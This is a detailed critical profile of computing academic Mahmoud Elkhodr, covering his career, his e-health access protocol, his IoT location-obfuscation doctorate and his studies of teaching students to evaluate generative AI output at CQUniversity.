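# Mahmoud Elkhodr: career, research and public writing

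## Education and academic posts, from 2006

Mahmoud Elkhodr is a computing academic at the Sydney campus of CQUniversity Australia (Central Queensland University). Elkhodr leads research there on cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, the Internet of Things and emerging networks, according to Roberts (2026) in *Smart cities of the future could think for themselves*, an article for the university's news site. Before starting an academic career in Sydney, Elkhodr worked in IT management in Lebanon and Ghana for about three years. Elkhodr's earliest research, from 2010 and 2011, dealt with access to patients' medical records, and the doctorate that followed was about location privacy. More recent work includes studies of how students use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, and a teaching framework called Structured AI-Guided Education (SAGE). Elkhodr developed SAGE with Ergun Gide, a CQUniversity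 professor, according to Roberts (2026) in *CQUniversity leads shift in AI-ready education*.

### The Internet of Things

The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects, sensors and appliances that connect to networks and exchange data. In the doctoral thesis *Preservation and Management of Location Privacy in the Internet of Things* (2016), Elkhodr divides these "things" into physical ones, such as industrial robots and electrical equipment, and virtual ones, such as web services, which exist only as information. A physical thing needs a device that links it to the network. Elkhodr follows the International Telecommunication Union's definition, under which the device must be able to communicate but need not be able to sense or act on its surroundings. Messages can pass between a person and a thing or between two things.

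For example, in a house with automatic heating, a motion sensor in the hallway sends radio messages to a controller, which turns the boiler down after an hour without movement. The owner's phone sends its position to the same controller, which turns the boiler up again as the owner nears home. A month of these messages also records when the house is empty, when people go to bed and where the owner spends the day.

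People using a computer usually know when they are exchanging data, but sensors collect it automatically and record precise times and places. Elkhodr expected sensors to spread through homes, streets, shops and cars, and people to carry them. Most location-based services do not need a user's identity, as Elkhodr points out, but anyone who combines a location with the time and the activity may be able to work it out. In the heating example, a phone's location at the same address every night reveals a good deal about its owner, even without a name. Elkhodr treats the protection of the information itself separately from the risk that a third party will profile people and track their movements without consent, and argues that privacy in the IoT includes controlling how information reaches others as well as being able to hide it.

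The hardware adds another difficulty, because many things in the IoT have to be cheap and run for years on a battery, whereas most existing privacy protections were designed for computers and phones. Some methods for wireless sensor networks did allow for low power, but in Elkhodr's view they did not cope with the variety of devices in the IoT or with its scale. The thesis cites an estimate by Cisco, the network equipment company, that there would be more than 50 billion connected devices by 2020.

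### Degrees and posts

The fullest dated account of Elkhodr's career is a first-person profile written for CQUniversity. It begins with a Bachelor of Science from The Open University in the United kingdom in 2006, with second-class honours in the first division. That year Elkhodr also worked in Lebanon as an IT manager for an employer named in the profile only as "MEA". Elkhodr was then IT manager for the telecommunications company MTN in Kumasi, Ghana, from 2007 to 2009, and for BR Money and Travel in Australia from 2010 to 2014. The Australian post overlapped with study and teaching in Sydney. Elkhodr also took short-term work as a business analyst, software engineer and consultant. The consulting in Sydney was mainly on cybersecurity.

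All the later degrees are from Western Sydney University, then called the University of Western Sydney. Elkhodr studied for a Master of Information and Communication Technologies in 2009 and 2010, a research master's degree in 2010 and 2011, and a PhD between 2012 and 2016. The university recognised Elkhodr as a high-achieving graduate in February 2011. The International Postgraduate Research Scholarship and the Australian Postgraduate Award, both dated March 2012, paid for full-time doctoral study. Seyed Shahrestani supervised the doctorate, with Hon Cheung as co-supervisor. Both had written papers with Elkhodr during the master's research. The thesis is dated March 2016.

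Elkhodr taught at Western Sydney University from 2009 to 2017. A second self-written profile, for the university, lists units in object-oriented analysis and web technologies from 2010, human-computer interaction from 2014, and network security and advanced networking from 2015. The later units were closer to Elkhodr's research. Elkhodr also founded and chaired the university's chapter of the IEEE, the international engineering association, and represented research students on a committee of the university's senate in 2015 and 2016. In 2019 and 2020, Elkhodr was nomination chairman for the IEEE's New South Wales section.

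In 2015, while still teaching at Western Sydney, Elkhodr began working at Victoria University, which is based mainly in Melbourne but had a Sydney campus. Elkhodr started as a sessional lecturer, employed by the teaching period, then ran the academic side of the Sydney campus until 2018. By Elkhodr's own account, the team included five course coordinators, support staff and more than 70 academics, for about 4,000 students.

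None of the public profiles gives the year Elkhodr joined CQUniversity. The best evidence is the publisher's page for *Enabling Technologies and Architectures for Next-Generation Networking Capabilities*, which Elkhodr edited and IGI Global released in October 2018. The line under the title gives the editor's affiliation as Central Queensland University. If that line dates from the book's release, Elkhodr had moved by then, which fits the end of the Victoria University post. This evidence is not conclusive, because the biography lower on the page still lists Elkhodr at Western Sydney.

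The date of Elkhodr's promotion to senior lecturer is also undocumented, but it falls between April 2020 and April 2026. Elkhodr was a lecturer when the Australian government released its contact-tracing app COVIDSafe in April 2020. This title appears on *Mahmoud Elkhodr*, an author page on Healthed, a medical education site that republished an article by Elkhodr about the app. An author page at Times Higher Education, a publication about universities, gives Elkhodr's title as "senior lecturer in cybersecurity". It features *Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy* (2026), an article by Elkhodr and Gide that appeared on 23 April.

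### Where the profiles disagree

Both university profiles are self-written and out of date. The Western Sydney University profile still describes Elkhodr as a lecturer there and a sessional lecturer at Victoria University, although its list of publications continues to 2023. The CQUniversity profile mentions a student project on COVID-19, so Elkhodr must have revised it in 2020 or later, but it still gives the title "Lecturer". So does the author profile at The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public with professional editors. The sources therefore conflict because some give an older title, and Elkhodr is now a senior lecturer.

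The other differences are harder to settle. Elkhodr's title at Victoria University is "Academic Manager" in the CQUniversity profile and "Academic Director" at The Conversation. The first has somewhat better support, since Elkhodr uses it in the first person and describes the job's duties, but no document from Victoria University confirms either. The countries where Elkhodr did early IT work are also uncertain. Elkhodr lists Ghana, Lebanon and Australia for CQUniversity, but Ghana, Malaysia and Australia for Western Sydney. Only the Lebanese post has a stated year and employer.

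Elkhodr's profiles give two names for what is almost certainly one research master's degree, since the dates fit the only research master's thesis in Western Sydney's records, from 2011. The CQUniversity profile lists a "Master of Research", although the letters after Elkhodr's name at the top include "MSc". The Western Sydney profile uses the more frequent name, "MSc(Hons)", which The Conversation writes out in full.

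Anyone searching for Elkhodr's publications needs two spellings of the surname. The thesis, research papers and public articles use "Elkhodr". CQUniversity uses "El Khodr" in its staff directory and for the editor of the 2018 book in its repository.

### Patient records on portable devices, 2010 to 2011

Elkhodr's first research, for a master's degree, concerned the care of older people at home. A monitoring system in the home sends readings to a healthcare provider, whose server stores them in the patient's electronic health record. A visiting nurse or doctor may need to read or update that record on a phone, over the internet. *Improving e-health security through trust negotiation*, the 2011 thesis, starts from the risks that the record crosses networks the provider does not control and that phones are lost or stolen.

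Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption protocol, addresses the first risk by scrambling traffic between an app and a server so that an eavesdropper cannot read it. TLS cannot help if a thief has the phone and knows the password, so Elkhodr, Shahrestani and Cheung designed the Ubiquitous Health Trust Protocol (UHTP), which makes further checks inside the encrypted session. They describe it in most detail in a 2011 conference paper with the same title as the thesis, *Improving e-Health Security Through Trust Negotiation*.

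Trust negotiation is an exchange of digital credentials through which one party satisfies another that it should have access. A credential can be any attribute that the other side is able to check, such as a job title, a citizenship or a membership, so the decision need not rest on identity alone. Other researchers had used the method between strangers, who reveal credentials to each other in turns. UHTP is more rigid. Both sides know beforehand what the server will ask for, and the server already holds the right answers. The person asking for access is the healthcare professional, and the request goes through these steps:

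1. The phone and the server open a TLS session, and everything after this point travels encrypted.
2. The professional enters a username and password. The server looks for the username and then checks that the password belongs to it.
3. The server asks the phone to identify itself. Without involving the user, the app sends the phone's unique equipment number and the serial number of its SIM card, and the server compares them with its list of registered devices.
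4. The server asks for the phone's GPS coordinates, and the professional requests a particular patient's record. A function called Match Location compares the coordinates with the address on file for that patient. The request passes if the two match or lie within an allowed range.
5. The server looks up the professional's role, for instance doctor or nurse, and opens the record only if that role carries permission to see it.

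The session expires if the phone sends nothing when the server requests a credential. An unregistered phone or a wrong location stops the process. A professional whose role does not permit access to one record may go back and request another.

A password does not prove who is using it. Under UHTP, it works only on a registered phone, and a thief with both the password and the right phone would still have to be at or near the patient's home to open the record. The location check also stops a nurse who is visiting one patient from browsing the records of patients across the city. The design assumes that the professional is with the patient, so a doctor who takes an urgent call about the patient from somewhere else could not open the record this way.

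Elkhodr and colleagues do not discuss some of the protocol's weaknesses. The server relies on the phone for the equipment number and the coordinates, so someone who tampered with the app might send copied or false ones. The paper presents the protocol as authenticating the patient too, but the server identifies the patient only by a registered address. Each visiting professional also has to disclose an exact position to the provider's server, a small privacy problem of the kind that Elkhodr took up on a much larger scale in the doctorate, from 2012.

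The three researchers built the protocol into an Android app, with a server program to receive the credentials. They ran the app on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone on a computer, and found it fully functional. They concluded that the results showed significant improvements in security, and in a journal article of the same year, *Ubiquitous health monitoring systems* (2011), they claimed such improvements over access control based on identity alone. The test was too limited to measure any improvement, since the conference paper reports no simulated attacks, no comparison with a password-only system and no use by nurses or doctors. The test did show that the checks can run in sequence inside a TLS session. The case for better security rests on the reasoning about stolen passwords and phones, which is sound but limited. The researchers did not test how well GPS could determine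 whether a real phone was inside a patient's house.

Elkhodr, Shahrestani and Cheung published several related versions of the work. In *Securing ubiquitous access in U-health monitoring systems*, another conference paper of 2011, they called their method the Health Authentication Approach. They returned to the name UHTP in a book chapter, *Preserving the privacy of patient records in health monitoring systems* (2013), which describes the experience of programming it in Java. The only limitation they acknowledged in the Seville conference paper was that they had not examined the security of the monitoring system on the patient's side, which they left to future research.

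## Doctoral research on location privacy, and the edited books, 2012 to 2019

When Elkhodr began the doctorate in 2012, people using location-based services on a phone could usually choose only between sharing their location and withholding it. Sensors that report automatically make even that choice difficult. In the thesis, Elkhodr asked how a cheap, battery-powered device could control who learned its location, and how precisely, with little or no help from its owner. Elkhodr states the principle more broadly in *Doctor Mahmoud Elkhodr*, a self-written profile for Western Sydney University, saying that objects with access to people's personal information should not communicate "in an uncontrolled manner".

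Elkhodr cites tests with TaintDroid, a research tool that tracks data leaving an Android phone, in which 15 of 30 popular apps sent users' locations to advertising servers. Elkhodr expected the IoT to make such records easier to combine. In what Elkhodr called an "automated invasion attack", a program gathers data from phones, social networks and household devices and links them step by step. Matching a car's log with a phone's, for instance, could show whose car it is, and regular trips to a clinic could suggest an illness.

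Many existing protections relied on anonymity, which hides whose location a record describes. They did not let the owner vary the location's precision for different uses. A fire-detection service, for example, needs a sensor's exact position, while an application that reports temperatures may need only the general area. Elkhodr therefore turned to obfuscation, which protects a location by reporting a less precise or altered one.

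### Rand and Dispersion

The thesis compares its own method with two older ones, Rand and Dispersion. Rand reports a random point inside a circle of radius r around the true location. Dispersion picks a point in the same way, then draws a second circle around it with half the radius and reports a random point inside that circle. The location reported by Dispersion can be up to 1.5r from the true one, compared with r for Rand.

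Both methods produce points without regard to what is there, so near a coastal city such as Sydney, some of the points fall in the sea. Anyone who receives such a point knows that the sensor is elsewhere unless it is on a boat, and may be able to rule out a boat by knowing where boats can go. A point inside a building that is closed at that hour would also look suspicious. Elkhodr took this criticism from earlier work by Damiani, Bertino and Silvestri, who argued that an adversary with enough geographical knowledge could infer sensitive information from locations altered by geometry alone.

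### Semantic Obfuscation

Elkhodr, Shahrestani and Cheung (2014) introduced an alternative called Semantic Obfuscation, or S-Obfuscation, in *A semantic obfuscation technique for the Internet of Things*, presented at a conference in Sydney. The technique replaces the true location with a real address chosen in advance.

The thesis sets out the method in full. It starts by classifying places in a tree based on Australian postal addresses. The country is at the top, followed by states, suburbs, streets and individual addresses. Each place has a label, and the labels on the path down from the top form its "node address". If Australia is 1, New South Wales is 2a, Sydney is 3a and George Street is 4a, then one building in George Street might be 1.2a.3a.4a.5a.

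Every street has a base point, one address that stands in for all the others, and larger areas have base points too. In the thesis's set notation, a location L belongs to a set, the set to a collection of sets, and the collection to a master collection. Each of the three has its own base point, and the level of obfuscation determines which one replaces L. There are five levels, including the true location and a dummy. The examples in the table come from the thesis's tests, which used 452–456 George Street as the true address.

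| Level | Location reported | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true location | 452–456 George Street, Sydney |
| 1 | An address in the same street | 37 George Street, Sydney |
| 2 | An address in the same suburb | 26 York Street, Sydney |
| 3 | An address in a wider area | 48 Blue Street, North Sydney |
| 4 | A dummy location | None given |

Elkhodr explains the choice of level with a scenario. Bob owns a sensor at 22 George Street. He is willing to let applications know that it is in George Street, but not where in the street. He chooses Level 1, and the method replaces the sensor's location, 1.2a.3a.4a.5a, with the street's base point, 1.2a.3a.4a.5b, which is 35 George Street. The sensor can still take part in a service that needs a location. To reveal only that the sensor is somewhere in Sydney, Bob chooses Level 2, and the reported address may be in a different street.

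Bob's answer at Level 1 gives the wrong building but the right street, so it is still useful to anyone who needs only the street. At Level 4, however, Elkhodr's prototype produced the dummy by randomising the latitude and longitude without using the classification, so the dummy could land in the sea, as a Rand point can.

### A request through the management platform

S-Obfuscation is one component of the Internet of Things Management Platform (IoT-MP), a layer of software between devices and the applications that use their data. Platforms such as Axeda and Kaa already connected devices to cloud services. In *A Middleware for the Internet of Things* (2016), an article drawn from the thesis, Elkhodr, Shahrestani and Cheung say that IoT-MP adds protection for users' location privacy.

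Elkhodr borrowed the structure from network management, in which a central manager supervises many machines through small programs called agents. A request for a sensor's location goes through these steps:

1. The sensor's agent, which runs on the sensor or on a nearby device such as a phone, sends readings and locations to a manager. The manager stores them in a database.
2. An application asks for the location over the internet. Its request includes the sensor's identifier, the application's own identifier and a secret token that the application received when it registered. A directory called the Manager of Managers looks up which manager is responsible for the sensor and forwards the request.
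3. The manager checks the token and then checks that the sensor's owner has approved the application. If either check fails, the application receives an error message.
4. The manager's privacy module works out the context, which consists of the network the sensor is using, the sensor's location, the date and time, and the identity of the application.
5. The module compares this context with any policy that the owner has set. For example, a policy might reveal only the suburb when the sensor is on the home Wi-Fi on a Sunday between 8 am and 6 pm. If no policy fits, a default applies, which can be a fixed level of obfuscation, a refusal or a message asking the owner for permission.
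6. The policy determines the level, and the S-Obfuscation component finds a base point for it. The manager returns the altered location to the application.

The design suits cheap hardware because the manager does most of the processing. The owner sets the policies beforehand and does not have to approve each request. However, the manager holds the true location of every device, so the owner has to trust whoever runs it. In the prototype, the web application that acted as manager also sent the sensor's GPS position to Google's geocoding service, which converts coordinates into street addresses. Elkhodr writes that the service was not made aware of the device's true location or identity, but the thesis's own description of the process contradicts the claim about location.

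### Experiments with Bluetooth sensors

Elkhodr tested the platform with five Texas Instruments sensors that used Bluetooth Low Energy, a version of Bluetooth for devices with small batteries. Elkhodr attached the sensors to household objects, including a microwave oven and a set of keys, and used an Android phone as their agent. Owners could set policies in a phone app, and a second web application requested a sensor's location and showed the answer on a map. Elkhodr designed twenty test cases for the obfuscation levels and reports three in detail. The addresses in the table come from these three cases, all of which produced a location at or near a suitable base point.

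Finding the true location was harder. The phone used a formula to estimate its distance from each sensor based on signal strength, then sorted the results into three bands: within 10 metres, within 50 metres and farther away. In an open hall, it wrongly put a sensor 48 metres away in the farthest band. Elkhodr concluded that the formula was unreliable, although Bluetooth could show whether a sensor was within a few metres.

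In the last stage, a lamp connected by Wi-Fi was meant to switch on when a sensor reached a particular address. The first attempt failed because the program required two sets of GPS coordinates to match exactly. Elkhodr changed the rule to accept any position within 100 metres, and the lamp came on. He says the platform preserved the sensor's location privacy throughout, but the policy in the documented test disclosed the true location. Obfuscation might well have stopped the lamp from working, because the Level 1 address in the table is about 360 metres from the true one, outside the 100-metre limit. An owner who wants this kind of automation has to trust the application with a fairly exact position.

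### The comparison with Rand and Dispersion

The thesis's best-known figures come from a separate test. Elkhodr reports that, at Level 3, S-Obfuscation obscured locations 60% better than Dispersion and 50% better than Rand. Both figures are based on the prediction rate, which Elkhodr defines as an adversary's ability to detect whether a location is real or fake. He calculated it without an adversary, by converting each altered location into an address and scoring it 1 if the address was detailed enough to identify a street and 0 if it was not. Despite the name, a higher prediction rate is better for privacy, because more of the false locations could pass as real.

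In ten trials at Level 3, with a radius of 50 kilometres for the two older methods, all ten S-Obfuscation locations had a usable address, compared with five for Rand and four for Dispersion. The reported improvements are therefore differences in percentage points, 60 over Dispersion and 50 over Rand. In another ten trials, with a radius of 10 kilometres, nine Rand locations and seven Dispersion locations had a usable address. Elkhodr reports only one case with a radius of 2 kilometres, in which all three methods succeeded.

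S-Obfuscation was bound to score 100%, as Elkhodr acknowledges in the thesis, because he had chosen real addresses as base points and entered them in the database by hand. The comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage by moving their locations much farther. A random point in a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres is on average about 33 kilometres from the centre, whereas the Level 3 address in the table is 3.3 kilometres from the true one. Central Sydney is near the coast, so a large circle around it includes a lot of sea.

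A more basic limitation is that the score measures whether a false location looks real, not how well it hides the true one. In his thesis abstract, Elkhodr claims that S-Obfuscation makes a device's actual location harder to infer, but the trials did not test this. He and his colleagues made the narrower claim in 2014 that the false locations are harder to detect as false. The trials support that claim when the person trying to detect them only checks whether an address exists.

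At Level 2 the prototype chose at random between base points in Kent Street and York Street, so a determined adversary who asked repeatedly about a stationary sensor would see it jump between the two streets and know that some of the answers were false. Anyone who learned the list of base points could recognise them immediately. S-Obfuscation has an advantage over Rand when someone asks many times, although Elkhodr did not test it. The average of many Rand points approaches the centre of the circle, which is the true location, whereas the average of a few fixed base points does not reveal where the sensor is. He also did not test the method against the linking of records from several devices, a danger that the thesis describes at length.

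### Simulated networks

With only five sensors, Elkhodr could not test how the platform would behave on a large network, so he used simulations. One set used ZigBee, a short-range radio standard for devices that send little data and need long battery life. Another used IEEE 802.11ah, a low-power form of Wi-Fi with a range of up to a kilometre. That standard was still in development, and Elkhodr had to adapt an existing model of ordinary Wi-Fi.

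The first ZigBee network had seven nodes: a manager, two agents, two sensors and two applications requesting data. The policy allowed both applications to receive a sensor's temperature but only one to receive its location, and the traffic log confirmed that the other did not receive the location. Elkhodr then simulated 500 ZigBee devices under one manager, connected several such clusters, and combined ZigBee and 802.11ah in a network of more than 3,000 devices. In each case Elkhodr changed the policies, and the logs showed that the platform applied them. In the first network, which Elkhodr describes most fully, the sensors' locations were fixed values written into the code. The simulations therefore tested whether the software applied its policies, not how well S-Obfuscation hides a location.

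Elkhodr also concluded that the platform had no noticeable impact on power use or delay. Messages crossed the ZigBee network in less than 7.5 milliseconds, and a device of either kind used less than 3 millijoules to send a packet. Delays rose as the networks grew. The figures are low, but the thesis does not compare them with the same networks without the platform, so they do not show how much power use or delay the platform added.

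Elkhodr acknowledges several other gaps. The thesis assumes that only authorised applications connect to the manager, but Elkhodr had not validated the security services meant to ensure this. The simulations did not measure how the platform's messages affect batteries over the long term, or the delays that storing thousands of sensors' data over a long period might cause. Other researchers had by then suggested adding a reputation system to improve how the platform authorises applications, but Elkhodr left authentication to future work.

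### Edited books

The thesis lists twelve publications that came out of the research, from a review of mobile location privacy in 2012 to the article on the platform in 2016. Four are book chapters, all written with Shahrestani and Cheung. They cover research challenges in the IoT, its applications, the wireless technologies behind it and the management platform. Three were for collections that Qusay Hassan edited, alone or with others. Hassan, Elkhodr and Shahrestani, who had supervised Elkhodr's doctorate, then worked together as editors.

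*Networks of the future* (Elkhodr, Hassan and Shahrestani, 2018) is a 490-page edited book of 22 chapters, published by CRC Press. The first of its four parts covers cognitive radio, in which devices look for unused frequencies and switch to them. The second covers 5G and software-defined networking, where central software controls how a network directs its traffic. The third covers networks that combine different technologies, including ways for them to repair faults and save energy. The last part, on big data and the IoT, includes the two chapters closest to the subject of the doctorate, one on a method for anonymising large data sets and the other a survey of IoT security.

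Western Sydney University's research catalogue classes the volume as an "authored book", but library records name Elkhodr and colleagues as its editors, and the university profile lists no chapter by Elkhodr in it. The available contents lists do not give the chapters' authors, so it is unclear whether Elkhodr wrote one.

Elkhodr was the only editor of *Enabling Technologies and Architectures for Next-Generation Networking Capabilities*, a 384-page book with a copyright date of 2019. It covers many of the same subjects as the CRC Press book, including 5G, software-defined networking and the search for unused frequencies, and adds cryptography. Elkhodr intended it for engineers, network administrators, researchers and graduate students. IGI Global's list of Elkhodr's publications includes the book but no chapter by Elkhodr in it. The chapters on that list appeared in other volumes, and one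 of them, "Internet of Things Research Challenges", appeared in two collections. Neither the publisher's list nor the Western Sydney University profile includes a third edited book.

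## Research at CQUniversity and the turn to generative AI in teaching

At CQUniversity, Elkhodr returned to research on protecting patients' data. The 2011 protocol had relied on a password, a registered phone and a location. In *A smart biometric identity management framework*, Farid, Elkhodr and colleagues (2021) proposed identifying patients by signals from their bodies. Ergun Gide, who later developed SAGE with Elkhodr, was one of the five authors.

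The framework is for people whose wearable sensors send health data from home to a hospital's cloud servers. It uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which uses light to detect changes in blood volume under the skin. When a patient enrols, a gateway on the home network makes an encrypted template from these signals, keeps a copy and sends another to the hospital. When the patient later sends data, the gateway and then the hospital compare the new signals with the template. The design uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

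Farid and colleagues tested user recognition on a public dataset from 25 people who had each worn a prototype smartwatch for five minutes while seated. They merged each person's ECG and PPG into one signal, trained a neural network on 70% of the data to distinguish one valid user from everyone else, and tested it on the other 30%. The network made no errors with either ten people or all 25.

Training and test data for that result came from the same short recordings, so the test does not show that the network would recognise someone on another day. The "attackers" were represented by other participants' ordinary signals, not forgeries. An earlier system tested on ten people had also reached 100% using PPG alone, so the case for combining the signals depends on the argument that two are harder to forge than one. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only seated users and had not validated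 the security of the whole system.

### ChatGPT in the classroom, 2023

Elkhodr's research on generative AI began with its use in teaching, about half a year after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Some educators wanted to ban the tool because students could cheat with it, while others wanted to teach students to use it responsibly. In *ICT students' perceptions towards ChatGPT*, Elkhodr, Gide and colleagues (2023) tried it as a classroom aid with 52 information technology students at CQUniversity.

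Each of three classes split into two groups. One group could use ChatGPT while the other had only search engines and lecture materials, and then the groups swapped. The students analysed a scenario, described typical users and sketched the screens of an application. Instructors scored the work out of 5 on user flow, meaning how easily someone could find their way through the application, and on the content and its arrangement. The students also wrote about the experience.

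| Class | Students | User flow, without and with ChatGPT | Content, without and with ChatGPT | Found ChatGPT helpful or very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates on campus | 15 | 1.6, 3.0 | 2.4, 3.0 | 12 |
| Undergraduates online | 18 | 1.4, 3.0 | 1.8, 3.0 | 12 |
| Postgraduates | 19 | 1.8, 3.2 | 2.35, 3.15 | 7 |

Scores rose in every class. Elkhodr and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT helped more with user flow than with layout because user flow called for ideas and scenarios, while improving the layout required students to turn its text into drawings. The postgraduates were less enthusiastic, and nine of the 19 did not enjoy using ChatGPT.

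The figures have problems. Because the groups swapped, half of each class should have used ChatGPT for the first task and half for the second, but the published results treat all students as having done the first task without ChatGPT and the second with it. If they did, practice could explain part of the improvement. Some of the percentages are also wrong. For example, a rise from 1.4 to 3.0 is 114%, not the published 85.6%. The researchers also conclude that most students were willing to use such tools in future, but only 19 of the 52 said they were likely to, while 16 were neutral and 17 said they were unlikely to.

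The researchers warn that the sample was small, that students' prior knowledge differed, and that the study relied on students' own reports. They add that supervision may have encouraged students to use ChatGPT for learning rather than cheating, and they call for research in unsupervised settings.

### How SAGE works

Elkhodr and Gide then concentrated on teaching students to check what AI produces. *Integrating Generative AI in Cybersecurity Education* (Elkhodr and Gide, 2025) described the teaching method that SAGE builds on. They tried the method with 105 students and judged it by classroom observations, the students' reflections and the security policies they wrote.

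SAGE has two stages. Students first practise in tutorials, with an instructor's guidance, and then follow the same cycle in assessments with less help. Elkhodr and Gide (2026), in *Teaching students to think with AI*, an article for the university's website, explain the cycle in six steps:

1. **Generate.** Students use AI to draft something, such as a risk assessment. Lecturers supply the prompt at first, so that everyone starts from the same point, and students later write their own.
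2. **Evaluate.** Students compare the draft with an outside standard. A nursing student, for example, might check clinical advice against published health guidelines.
3. **Refine.** They correct errors and fill gaps, and record what they changed and why.
4. **AI Critic.** They ask the AI to act as, say, a senior auditor and challenge the revised work, and then they revise it again.
5. **Reflect.** They write about what the AI did well and where it failed.
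6. **Defend.** In a short supervised task, such as an oral explanation or a timed exercise, they show that they understand the work.

Students' central decision is whether to accept, modify or reject each AI suggestion. They should accept a suggestion that improves the work, modify one that needs to fit the case better, and reject one that misses users' needs or breaks a principle of the subject. They record each decision and a written justification in a table, so that the lecturer can mark the reasoning as well as the result. In an assessment, only the Defend step has to be supervised. Elkhodr and Gide added this step after an audit of students' work from late 2025, and the studies below do not test it.

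### A worked task: screens for a supermarket kiosk

In one assessment, groups of postgraduate students design a self-service kiosk for a supermarket called GreenHarvest, whose customers include older people and Indigenous community members. Each group sketches a home page and a search results page for users over 65 who have little experience with computers and will be standing at the kiosk for two or three minutes. Before using AI, the group explains its design in 200 to 250 words.

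The group then describes the screens to an AI system and uses a standard prompt to request an evaluation against Jakob Nielsen's ten usability principles. The students must implement exactly four of the AI's suggestions, modify three and reject three. For each suggestion, they record the principle involved, how serious the problem is according to the AI, and how the change would affect older users. They also write a justification of 50 to 75 words.

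Groups generally accepted suggestions to show progress indicators and confirmation messages, since these help in almost any interface. They often modified suggestions about icons and labels to suit older customers. They rejected live chat because the kiosk had no staff, and voice control because supermarkets are noisy. A good justification for rejecting voice control would explain the noise problem and weigh what a customer with poor eyesight might lose.

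### The study of 18 groups

The kiosk task was one of three assessments in a unit on systems analysis, the work of establishing what an organisation needs from a computer system and designing it. Elkhodr and Gide released the results as a preprint, *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum*, in November 2025, and published them in the journal *STEM Education*, as *AI leads, humans lead, or collaborate?*, in March 2026. Both papers report the same 18 groups, with the same marks and nearly all the same figures, so the journal article is a later account of the same study, not a replication.

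Twenty-one groups took part, but Elkhodr and Gide excluded three that had not followed the templates, which may have removed some of the least engaged students. The remaining 18 were all at CQUniversity, with 13 in Brisbane, two in Melbourne, two in Sydney and one online. The journal article describes them correctly, but the preprint's abstract mistakenly places them at "four Australian universities". The main statistics come from the Brisbane groups alone, which had 52 students, about 90% of them international students from the Indian subcontinent.

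In the first assessment, on requirements, each group wrote eight short statements of what users needed, then asked ChatGPT for more and combined the two sets into one list. Six of the Brisbane groups compared human and AI ideas and explained the trade-offs, five filtered the AI's ideas using their knowledge of the case, and two accepted them with little criticism. No group reached the top category, which required students to notice needs that both they and the AI had missed. Elkhodr and Gide emphasise that 11 of the 13 groups (84%) went beyond passive acceptance. However, the instructions required every group to reject at least two AI suggestions, so no group could accept them all.

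The second assessment tested whether students could correct a model. They described how a loyalty-card member places an express order, and the AI converted the description into the components of a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves between people, processes and stores of data. In one recurring error, the AI sent the payment confirmation to the payment company instead of the customer. The 13 groups recorded 104 corrections:

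| Type of error | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Wrong structure | 30% |
| Missing elements | 27% |
| Wrong meaning | 26% |
| Wrong notation | 15% |
| Features outside the specification | 2% |

The total averages eight corrections per group, the required minimum, so it shows that groups completed the exercise but not how many errors they missed. Another figure is ambiguous. Elkhodr and Gide write in the preprint's abstract that 55% of groups struggled to identify errors about what belongs inside the system, but their results section takes this percentage from the corrections that groups made, which suggests that those groups had found such errors.

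In the third assessment, the kiosk design, groups made 130 decisions. They implemented or modified 95% of suggestions about showing the system's status and rejected 90% of those that did not suit the kiosk's setting. Elkhodr and Gide interpret the high rejection rate as a sign of growing professional confidence. However, the instructions required every group to reject three suggestions, so students' willingness to reject them is not evidence of judgement, although their choice of which ones to reject is some evidence of it.

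The most interesting result concerns accessibility, which here means the needs of older and Indigenous customers. About 85% of the Brisbane groups explicitly considered these needs in the requirements, 10% in the diagrams and 90% in the screen designs. There were 13 groups, so 10% must be one or two of them. These customers were mentioned in the materials for the first and third assessments but deliberately left out of those for the second. Elkhodr and Gide conclude that students need reminders at every stage of a project.

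That advice is sensible, but the study cannot separate the effect of the reminders from that of the task. Data flow diagrams have no standard way to represent accessibility, so students might have left it out even with a reminder. The third assessment also required students to address the effect on older users in every justification, which partly explains the 90%.

### How strong the evidence is

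The study had no control group. Elkhodr and Gide defend this by arguing that students already use AI, so the useful question is how to teach them to judge it, not whether teaching with AI is better than teaching without it. This explains why they did not need a class without AI, but not why they had no class that used AI with ordinary instruction, which could have shown whether SAGE's particular steps made a difference. They also did not measure the same skills before and after the teaching, or follow the students beyond the term.

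The assessment was not independent either. In the preprint, Elkhodr and Gide acknowledge that one researcher was also an instructor, which may have influenced the results. According to the journal article, Elkhodr alone coded the students' written reasoning, without a formal check by a second person. Elkhodr and Gide report correlations such as 0.84 between the quality of a group's justifications and its ability to combine human and AI ideas. One person scoring both from the same texts could produce a high correlation even if the skills were separate. Gide is on the editorial board of *STEM Education*, but according to the journal article he took no part in its review.

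Elkhodr and Gide also acknowledge in both versions the small sample, the narrow range of students and the possibility that newer AI models will make different errors. They are franker in the preprint, where they concede that the fixed numbers of acceptances and rejections may have distorted students' decisions, and that the three assessments differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. The journal article's limitations section omits both points. They describe the findings there as exploratory, which is fair.

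### The audit of students' records

Elkhodr and Gide, who developed SAGE, raised the most serious challenge to it in *Embedding assurance within learning*, published in June 2026. They examined whether students' records of working with AI could be trusted, auditing 25 group reports by about 100 cybersecurity students from the last teaching term of 2025.

The groups had assessed risks at Koala Health, a fictional healthcare organisation. Their tables had to show the AI's rating of each risk, their own rating and the reason for any difference, and an appendix had to contain every prompt and the AI's complete replies. The audit checked whether the original exchanges were included, whether each claim about the AI could be traced to one of them, and whether the tables matched the replies. It also looked for specific reasons for changes and for reflections that dealt with cybersecurity and not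 just with saving time.

Only three of the 25 reports were substantially auditable, and one of those was incomplete because a group member had withdrawn. No report passed the traceability check. Of the 125 checks, 17 were passed, 44 were partly passed and 64 were failed. In one report, the students wrote that the AI had "underestimated" a risk, but the appendix contained no AI rating for that risk.

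Elkhodr and Gide point out that such gaps do not prove dishonesty, because students may have lost some exchanges or forgotten to include them. But a group could invent a convincing record, or have AI write it, with less effort than an honest group spent documenting its work. Checking the records roughly doubled the marking time. Elkhodr and Gide therefore recommend keeping take-home assignments for learning and adding the Defend step to verify what students understand. They have not yet reported whether this step works.

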